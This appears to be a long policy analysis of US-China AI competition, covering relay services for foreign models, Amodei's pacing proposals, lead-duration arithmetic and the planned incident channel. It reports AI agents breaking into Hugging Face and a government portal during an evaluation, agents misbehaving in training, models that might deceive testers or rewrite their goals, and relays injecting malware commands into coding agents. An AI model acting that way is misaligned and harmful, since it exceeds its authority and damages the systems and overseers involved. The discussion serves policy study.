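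The operator can also change the answers customers receive. The simplest fraud is to sell access to an expensive model but answer with a cheaper one, which customers may find hard to detect. The danger is greater with coding agents, which may run the commands they receive. An operator, or someone who has broken into its server, could add a command that installs malware on the customer's computer. The foreign developer would have no record of that command because the relay added it after the answer left the developer's system.

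Developers have understandable reasons to take these risks. The leading American laboratories do not officially serve mainland China, but their best models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, and a programmer can notice the difference in daily work. Relays accept Chinese forms of payment and work with popular coding tools, and some are cheaper than the official service. The programmer also benefits immediately, while the employer suffers most of the damage if its code leaks.

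Several Chinese laws apply, but none of them covers every use:

| Rule | What it means for relay services |
|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI (2023) | They cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, and let the CAC arrange the blocking of foreign services that break them. They do not cover a company's purely internal use |
| Cybersecurity Law | Operators of critical information infrastructure must store personal information and important data in China, and pass a security assessment before sending them abroad |
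| Data Security Law | It extends controls on exporting "important data" to other organisations |
| Personal Information Protection Law | It sets conditions for sending people's personal information abroad |
| Law on Guarding State Secrets | It forbids sending state secrets over the public internet without protection |

A relay that sells to the public without the required assessments is therefore very likely breaking the rules. It is less clear whether its customers are breaking the law. An engineer at a power company who submits network diagrams could be committing a serious offence, while a freelance programmer who submits ordinary game code may be breaking none of these laws.

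For many companies, the safest alternative is to run an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines, so that they don't send data to an outside provider. That reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it, because a badly configured local agent can expose as much data as a foreign service does. Chen warns that outsiders may take over open-source agent tools such as OpenClaw, nicknamed "Lobster" in China, and use them to control a device or extract users' information.

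### Objections to Chen's account

Martin notes that Chen says nothing about AI in China's own hacking operations. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations, though Western governments and companies have attributed many attacks to it. Earlier in the year, Recorded Future News reported on leaked technical documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. The platform's operators may also have used it to train AI to support such attacks. Zhou was more open than Chen about offensive uses. According to Reuters, he described AI that finds flaws as a national strategic asset, useful both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an advantage in attack.

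This makes Chen's account one-sided, but the Hunan case, if anything, supports his warning about capability. A small group inside China apparently got Claude to find serious flaws despite Anthropic's restrictions, and a hostile group elsewhere could presumably do the same with Chinese software.

Chen also puts political control first, with political security at the top of his list of risks and Party leadership at the top of his list of measures. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times* that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries, and that the article signals it will not compromise data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. The order of the lists supports Gao's reading, although a Chinese security minister would probably put the Party first whatever the subject. With these priorities, officials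 may spend more effort on countering rumours and deepfakes than on shortening the 43 days it takes to repair a flaw.

The article also supports China's policy of replacing foreign technology with domestic products. Chen describes American export controls and closed models as security risks, then recommends more research on domestic chips, frameworks and software. He presents China as the open alternative, calling AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap". Warning about foreign models helps him promote both the policy and this image of China. That interest is a good reason to question his remedies, particularly since domestic software can have as many flaws as foreign software, but it has little bearing on whether Mythos can find and exploit those flaws.

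Agencies with the opposite interests gave a similar warning, which is the best reply to all three objections. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape offensive and defensive cyber operations within months rather than years. These governments have no reason to help Beijing promote Chinese chips or discredit American companies. The concern also extends beyond Chen's ministry within China. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the CAC, told the September forum that traditional defences were struggling against organised, state-level attacks that use AI, and called for a national defence system built around AI.

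The agreement between Chen and the Western agencies is limited evidence, because all intelligence agencies have an interest in emphasising threats that only they can fully see, and the Five Eyes warning was also a forecast. But the tests by Cloudflare and UK AISI, which do not rely on either side's intelligence claims, support the same conclusion about capability. Chen and the Western agencies differ mainly over who is likely to attack whom, and his article contains no evidence on that question.

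## How the capability gap is used for and against slowing down

Chen's article takes no position on whether American companies should develop AI more slowly. Dario Amodei had raised that question the day before, and his answer depends on how far China is behind. Many of the replies also depend on the size of that gap, but people who accept roughly the same estimate of it draw opposite conclusions.

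### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

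He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argues that today even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. By pacing, he means that companies can keep training models but should take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have.

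His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

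Amodei thinks China limits the second step, because democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In a passage Qian quotes, Amodei therefore calls keeping the lead "as large as possible" a key part of pacing, since it provides "breathing room". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists some of the measures he proposes: not selling China advanced AI chips, cracking down on chip smuggling, and preventing unauthorised distillation.

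The American lead is probably six or seven months, or eight or nine if it includes unreleased American models, which is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. The United States could get that much time only if it widened the lead, if China slowed down as well, or if Chinese developers lost speed because they had less to copy.

Widening the lead would be difficult. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict rare earth exports and American data centres need many Chinese components. He also said that stopping Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad would require some monitoring of data centres in several countries. President Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, although Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry.

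Beijing might reduce distillation by trying to stop leaks. The relay services that Chen's ministry warned about can also supply Claude's answers to Chinese developers, so a crackdown on those services would help Amodei's plan.

### What the November essays changed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

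Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei has changed his mind about how to pace AI development. In September, Amodei suggested that governments could either limit the compute that companies use for capabilities research or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer.

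The speed limit is a waiting period during which people study a new model before it helps build the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the company needs the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A hostile article in Freedom Bunker reports that he called the delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of the lead. The overall American lead probably shrank by less, since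 other companies kept working, and Google alone had released four frontier models since mid-October.

Amodei's second essay is somewhat more relaxed about China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills on chip controls. The US lead is now both a limit on pacing and a reason to think that modest pacing is feasible.

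Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It does not mention China. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, which they would set using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests.

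Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would protect careful companies. Parekh points out that they give no role to government and propose no way to enforce the standards. This is consistent with Altman's statement in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But a voluntary standard among American companies would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so the proposal does not solve Amodei's problem with China.

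### The Chinese replies

Chinese critics of the American appeals relied on at least four different grounds, and evidence against one of them may not affect the others.

State newspapers questioned the Americans' motives, with *China Daily* using the phrase "coordinated play". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times* as saying the aim was to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. The charge about curbing development has some basis, since Amodei openly wants to keep advanced chips from China and make the American lead as large as possible. The charge about exclusion fits his plan less well, because its third step is to seek coordination with governments like China's. Even if the Americans' motives are selfish, they could still be right about the danger.

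The Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", which implies that the Americans exaggerate the danger. If they do, nobody needs to slow down, in China or elsewhere. But the ministry's spokesman called for stronger safeguards the next day, so he was probably objecting to the alarm and what it implied about China more than to caution itself.

Xu's ground was lag. Of the four replies, this is the one that weakens automatically as Chinese models improve.

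At the Hong Kong forum on 2 December, Gao Wen and Gong Ke put development first and accepted limits only on specific systems. Gao's examples included systems that might rewrite their own goals. Putting development first is a general principle, so it would still apply if China caught up.

Gao's position also overlaps with what the American executives Amodei and Altman had proposed two days earlier. All three would restrict systems that cross some line, although Amodei also wants to slow the frontier as a whole. Someone worried about a system that rewrites its own goals would probably also worry about one that designs its successor, though the two are different. Press accounts that treated the panel as a rejection were right about a general slowdown but missed this common ground.

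Xue Lan's caution at the forum is a problem for all these proposals. If developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, they may find out too late to prevent harm. Tracking perplexity during training helps developers a little, but they can't use it to predict when a model will start to deceive its testers. Amodei's waiting period is less vulnerable to this problem because it would apply to every new model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone suspected it was dangerous.

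Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Even Chinese scholars who favour talks may reject these terms. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls, and that dialogue on sensitive technical issues first requires mutual political trust.

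### One gap, opposite policies

American opponents of slowing down also cite the capability gap. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who argued that "every month counts" when the lead is as short as he estimates. In the opinion piece *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) endorses Trump's reply to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins".

In July, Anthropic urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By November, its chief executive was arguing that the gap was large enough to allow for precautions.

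| Claim about the gap | Conclusion | What else the conclusion requires |
|---|---|---|
| China is behind | Chinese developers should speed up (Xu) | Staying behind is dangerous, and the risks of speed are still some way off |
| China is behind | The United States has room to slow down (Amodei, ChinaTalk) | It can spend part of its lead without losing all of it |
| China is behind | The United States should keep its chip controls (Amodei) | The controls cause a good part of the gap |
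| China is close | The United States must not slow down (Sacks, Leavy) | Whoever is ahead at some point gains a lasting advantage |
| China is close | The United States should tighten its controls (Anthropic in July) | China is close because of chips and model outputs that Washington can cut off |
| China is close | The controls have failed and should go (Chinese critics of the controls) | The gap would be about the same without them |

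"Behind" and "close" describe nearly the same gap here. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, Amodei's of six to 12 and ChinaTalk's of six to seven all overlap, so a more precise measurement would not settle the dispute. Sacks and Amodei disagree mainly about how to use a lead. A country can safely give up some of its lead, as long as it keeps the rest, unless the first country to reach some level of AI wins permanently. In that case, any month spent on caution could make it lose.

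The idea that the AI race has a finish line is most plausible if recursive self-improvement gives the leader a permanent lead. But Amodei considers recursive self-improvement too dangerous to leave unchecked, so it is both the best reason for racing and one of the main reasons for slowing down.

Both claims about the gap support chip controls, which gives Chinese critics some reason to suspect that Washington would keep the controls regardless of the gap's measured size. However, the critics' claim that the controls failed is hard to prove. NDTV reports that China has narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, but it might have done so faster without them.

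### How long a lead lasts

A simple model shows how quickly a slowdown would use up the lead. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, counted in months of progress at the old rate. It then slows to a fraction *s* of its former speed, while the follower moves at a fraction *f* of its own former speed. If both used to advance at the same rate, the lead shrinks by (*f* − *s*) months each month, and it lasts:

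*T* = *L* / (*f* − *s*)

By then the leader is (1 − *s*) × *T* months behind its original schedule, which is the extra time gained by slowing down. The table assumes a lead of seven months. The values of *s* and *f* are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Leader's speed (*s*) | Follower's speed (*f*) | The lead lasts | Extra time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 28 months | 7 months |
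| 0.5 | 1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0 (a complete stop) | 1 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Indefinitely | No limit |

The first three rows reproduce Amodei's rule. If the follower doesn't slow down, a seven-month lead allows seven months of delay, whether the leader slows slightly for a long time or stops altogether. In the fourth row, the follower slows to three-quarters of its speed because it has less to copy, and the same lead allows 14 months of delay, which is within the year or two that Amodei wants.

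The follower could also speed up. If Chinese developers took Xu's advice, or Huawei's new chips arrived on time, and *f* rose to 1.25, a leader moving at half speed would keep its lead for only about nine months and gain less than five months.

ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13- to 14-month lag without American developers to follow allows a rough check on the 0.75 figure. If Chinese developers could continue at the normal rate on their own, and the benefit of following disappeared as the lead did, a leader at half speed would keep its lead for about 27 months (13.5 divided by 0.5), close to the 28 months in the table. But this calculation overstates how long the lead would last, because Chinese developers would keep many of the methods they had already learned. If they kept the whole benefit and continued at full speed, the lead would last only 14 months. The true figure is probably between the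 two and depends on how quickly copied advances go out of date.

The model can also be used to roughly estimate the effect of Amodei's speed limit. If a company normally took six months to build each new model and a 60- to 90-day wait were entirely lost time, its speed would fall to between two-thirds and three-quarters of what it was. A seven-month lead would then last 21 to 28 months even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

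### Restricting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways the United States might slow down. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test them.

ChinaTalk expects the first approach to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of compute shortens the lead by relatively few months. On IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage (four doublings) equals a 13-month lead, so each halving of American compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Cutting compute to half would leave roughly half of a seven-month lead, and cutting it to a quarter would leave almost none, so the conclusion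 depends on how severe the restriction is.

The second approach might not reduce the lead. In ChinaTalk's example, distillation and similar techniques give China about six months of progress. If American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from. In the model above, *s* stays near 1 while *f* falls, so the true gap could widen.

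But release delays do less to address the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay. ChinaTalk doesn't count them as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Delays mainly help with misuse, since they give testers time to find problems and defenders time to repair software before the public gets access.

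American companies can also try to make released models harder to copy, with mixed results. After OpenAI hid its models' full reasoning, its own testers recovered it less than 1% of the time, compared with 54% before, according to ChinaTalk. But when an agent writes code on a customer's computer, the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in agentic coding, the skill most relevant to hacking and self-improvement, so hiding the reasoning may slow them least there. By contrast, nobody outside a company can query a model it hasn't released.

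Anthropic's voluntary steps in November combined the two approaches. The company postponed pre-training, which slows its own progress. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This seems right for a modest slowdown, but a slowdown of several years would probably need Chinese participation. If both countries slowed equally, the United States would not use up its lead. But the chip controls that help the United States slow down alone are among the measures Jiang says China wants removed in return for cooperation.

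### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that numbers will persuade Washington to slow down. On her visit there, she asked people who wanted a larger lead how large would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by their policies, she thinks their implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

She argues that people worry about much more than frontier capability. They also point to China's talent, electricity and data, and to its success in selling AI, spreading open-weight models and putting the technology to use. Each of these can make China seem to be winning while its best models remain months behind. Qian considers most of them either irrelevant to pacing or poorly supported:

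- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into compute.
- Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Developers in both countries pre-train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet text. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese.

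A slowdown of a year or two would change little about any of this. Qian therefore sees the problem as mainly psychological, in that people who fear losing to China notice the evidence that confirms their fear. She warns that always insisting on getting further ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. It can also be self-defeating, because one way to get further ahead is to accelerate American AI through recursive self-improvement.

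Her question has an answer in principle. To run at speed *s* for *T* months without being overtaken by a follower running at speed *f*, the leader needs a lead of (*f* − *s*) × *T*. Slowing to half speed for two years would require a 12-month lead if Chinese developers kept their pace, and a six-month lead if they slowed to three-quarters. Officials could choose a figure in advance and commit to slowing down once the lead reached it. Qian's argument implies that they would avoid naming a figure, or raise it once the lead reached it.

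Some of the anxiety is reasonable, though. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, and a four-month lead would last only eight months at half speed if China didn't slow. Outsiders also can't tell how good a Chinese model is until it is released. Someone who believes losing the lead would be irreversible has good reason to plan for the low end of the range and add a margin. That justifies asking for a larger lead than the average estimate suggests, but the larger lead would still be a specific number, and nobody Qian asked could give her one.

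## What the United States and China have agreed on AI risk

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not agree to slow development, and the American chip controls stayed in place. By early December, neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work.

### From Geneva to Washington

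Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, after a meeting between Xi and President Biden the previous November. The Chinese delegation included the CAC and the industry ministry, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* credits this agreement to the Geneva talks. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years.

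Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Disputes over scope and timing then delayed the talks, according to 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, a Korean report that relays the *South China Morning Post*. The first session took place as part of September's trade negotiations in New York. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors who meet often, but the dialogue may suffer if the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, breaks down.

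Each government published its own account of the summit. The Chinese list of outcomes, carried in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh of eight items. It provides for a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes the same three elements but calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November".

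The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The wording hardly matters in the name of a dialogue, but it could matter in a written definition of an incident. A definition that covers only "super intelligence" might exclude the agents that broke into other organisations' computers in July, which were not superintelligent in the usual sense.

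### What happened after the summit

In mid-October, according to 최, working-level officials were trying to agree on a basic framework before the presidents met again at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen, and planned to settle the details later. They were also considering a permanent body that would include researchers and companies. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that either should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

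Meanwhile, the dispute over chips got worse. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting US-based companies. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

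At his meeting with Trump, Xi called for closer coordination to address AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

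Bessent claimed a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not authorise major operations by itself. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. However, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account mentions no limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

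It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Press reports in early December described the incident channel's status as uncertain and mentioned no follow-up AI meeting at Shenzhen. The governments could count the presidents' conversation at Shenzhen as the exchange, and The Korea Times had suggested in September that the phrase in the fact sheet referred to the presidents' meeting there. A working session between Bessent's and He's teams would be much better evidence of progress. The presidents' next meeting was scheduled for 14 and 15 December in Miami, with AI regulation among the expected topics, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

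The two militaries have had similar trouble. In September they promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and their working group met for two days in early November. But progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### What each government wants

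At a briefing on 28 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China still saw the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to the United States directly, 經濟通 reports. He was answering a reporter who suggested that the new mechanism looked more like an American idea than a Chinese one, since Washington preferred a narrow focus on safety and warnings while Beijing had favoured a wider approach that included ethical rules.

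China has also set up its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. 최 describes it as a way for Beijing to increase its influence over international AI governance, and contrasts it with Pax Silica, an American-led network of friendly countries. When a reporter asked in November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (translated from 第一财经).

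In a July speech in Shanghai, Xi opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security, by which Chinese officials mean using it to justify export controls and other barriers to trade in technology. On similar grounds, Beijing has warned Washington against banning Chinese open-weight models. Chen Yixin repeated the complaint, somewhat inconsistently, in an article that itself treats chips, technical standards and software ecosystems as security matters.

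The US government's first aim is to stay ahead of China in AI. Trump said the United States led by a year or more and that he did not want to "open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

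At home, the Trump administration relies on a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways", the kind of incident the channel with China would most obviously cover.

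Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that confidence in a large American lead gives Trump more room to approve talks, though Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, sees a difficulty on the Chinese side because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He said in remarks reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's limited results may be near the most that relations currently allow.

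### Six possible measures

Chen's fear of foreign models and Xu's argument that Chinese developers lag behind affect China's interest in each measure differently. Neither man has commented on most of these measures, so the table sets out the incentives their views create.

| Measure | Fear of foreign models | Lag argument | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A strong reason to want them | Makes them look cheap for China, which would expect to report less | Agreed in principle |
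| Shared definition of an incident | Favours a broad one | Favours one limited to the most advanced models | None published |
| Restraint in attacks on critical infrastructure | A strong reason to want it | Helps, since the United States would give up more | No agreement announced |
| Defensive access to models that find software flaws | A strong reason to ask for it | Points towards building Chinese models instead | No American offer announced |
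| Common evaluations | A reason to learn what American models can do | Makes tests of Chinese models seem less urgent | Exchange of methods expected |
| Limits on training | A reason to want American models limited, but not Chinese ones | A reason to refuse | Neither government supports them |

### Making the incident channel work

The channel is most useful if it can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The worry is realistic, since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal as well as Hugging Face. If the agent had breached a Chinese power company's network, Chen's ministry would have had to decide quickly whether American intelligence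 was responsible.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that the two governments need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, an agreed threshold for passing those reports to each other, and technical staff to handle them. China already partly meets the first need, because its 2025 rules make organisations report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The milestones announced for the American accord include auditors and internal controls but no duty to report incidents to the government. Washington might therefore learn about an escaped agent from the newspapers, as others did in July, and have no report to pass to Beijing.

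The claim that Chinese developers lag behind and are not yet exposed to frontier risks makes the channel for incident warnings attractive to Beijing at first. If dangerous incidents happen mostly in American laboratories, most of the warnings will go from Washington to Beijing. But Chinese officials who believe this may put little effort into finding incidents at home. American officials may also tire of the channel if they do nearly all the reporting, particularly since DeepSeek's and Alibaba's agents have already misbehaved in training.

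A shared definition of AI incidents would help with this, and Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University who spoke at the Hong Kong forum in December, has proposed that the two countries align theirs. The term could currently cover very different events. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

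The governments could define incidents by the model involved or by what happened. A definition based on capability or training compute would exempt most Chinese models for now, as the lag argument implies it should. A definition based on effects would cover more of the cases both countries care about, because even a fairly weak agent can get into a hospital's network. It could include, for example, any AI agent that gains unauthorised access to a computer in the other country. A definition based on effects would also avoid the dispute over "AI" and "super intelligence".

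Open-weight models complicate any definition of the duty to warn. Suppose someone in Brazil runs a modified copy of Kimi K3 that attacks an American bank. Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, would have no logs of the attack and no way to stop the model, so Beijing might know less about it than Washington. The governments would need to decide whether the duty falls on the country where the developer is based or the one where the model is running, which in this case is neither China nor the United States.

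Verification is difficult because a country that attacked deliberately could also use the channel to claim an accident. Suppose the sender would make this claim with probability *a* if the event really was an accident, and with probability *b* if it was an attack. The recipient should then update its estimate as follows:

odds of an accident after the message = odds before × *a* / *b*

If the recipient starts at even odds, and *a* is 90% and *b* is 60%, the message raises the probability of an accident only to 60%. If the sender must include evidence that an attacker could rarely fake, so that *b* falls to 10%, the probability rises to 90%. Such evidence could include detailed logs, the model's identity and a demonstration that the sender has shut the model down.

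But sharing convincing evidence would reveal secrets. Logs from an American agent would show Chinese officials how it broke in and how capable it is, and a Chinese company might fear that its logs would support American accusations of distillation. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two sides could agree in advance on a short standard report and share full logs only in the worst cases.

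According to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, an unofficial group of experts from both countries agreed to simulate typical military uses of AI to identify risks and develop crisis procedures. Officials could rehearse a response to an escaped AI agent in the same way and find out who fails to answer before a real emergency. In July, before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, and cited the stalled Geneva talks as a warning. This advice seems especially relevant because economic officials are in charge of the new dialogue.

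### Restraint, access and common tests

Chen's warning about critical infrastructure gives Beijing a clear reason to seek a promise that neither country will use AI to attack the other's power grids, hospitals or banks. The best American models are also much better than Chinese ones at building complete attacks, so the United States would give up more, which adds to Beijing's reason to seek the promise. Washington also has reason to want one, since Western governments have attributed many intrusions to China.

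The main problem is that governments deny such operations and outsiders often take months to discover them. A country could also gain access to a network and save it for later use without doing damage, which looks much like ordinary espionage. The military understanding that Bessent described would not help much, because a person can approve an attack on a power grid.

Access to models that find software flaws is probably what Chinese defenders want most and what Washington is least likely to give. A model that can find flaws in a Chinese bank's software can also find them in an American bank's. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended leaving access to American models, export controls and policy on open-source models out of the talks. Under the lag argument, China could also build its own models instead of asking for access.

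A more modest arrangement would be for an American company to run its model on widely used Chinese software and tell the maker what flaws it found. The maker could then repair the software without access to the model. However, Chinese rules give the government considerable control over how companies disclose flaws, so American officials would worry that the security services might exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it. Chinese officials would have the same worry about the American company.

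Common evaluations look more promising, since Bessent has said he expects an exchange on testing. The United States can now learn far more from tests than China can, because CAISI can download Kimi K3 and test it without asking, while Chinese institutes cannot download Claude Mythos. Beijing therefore has good reason to want American test results, even if Xu is right that Chinese models are not yet dangerous.

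The two sides could agree on a test, run it separately on their own models and exchange scores. Each would have to trust that the other had not trained its model on the test or picked the most convenient version. Some tests should not be shared, because a detailed test on hacking or biological weapons is partly a set of instructions. Tests of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox or obeys an order to stop would reveal less. They would also address keeping people in control, the one aim that Xi and Bessent have both publicly endorsed.

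### Limits on training

Both Chinese positions are arguments against limits on Chinese training. If Xu is right, the risks are still some way off and limits are premature. If Chen is right, China needs stronger models to defend itself. Trump also rejects limits, so the two governments agree on this point, China because it is behind and the United States because it wants to stay ahead.

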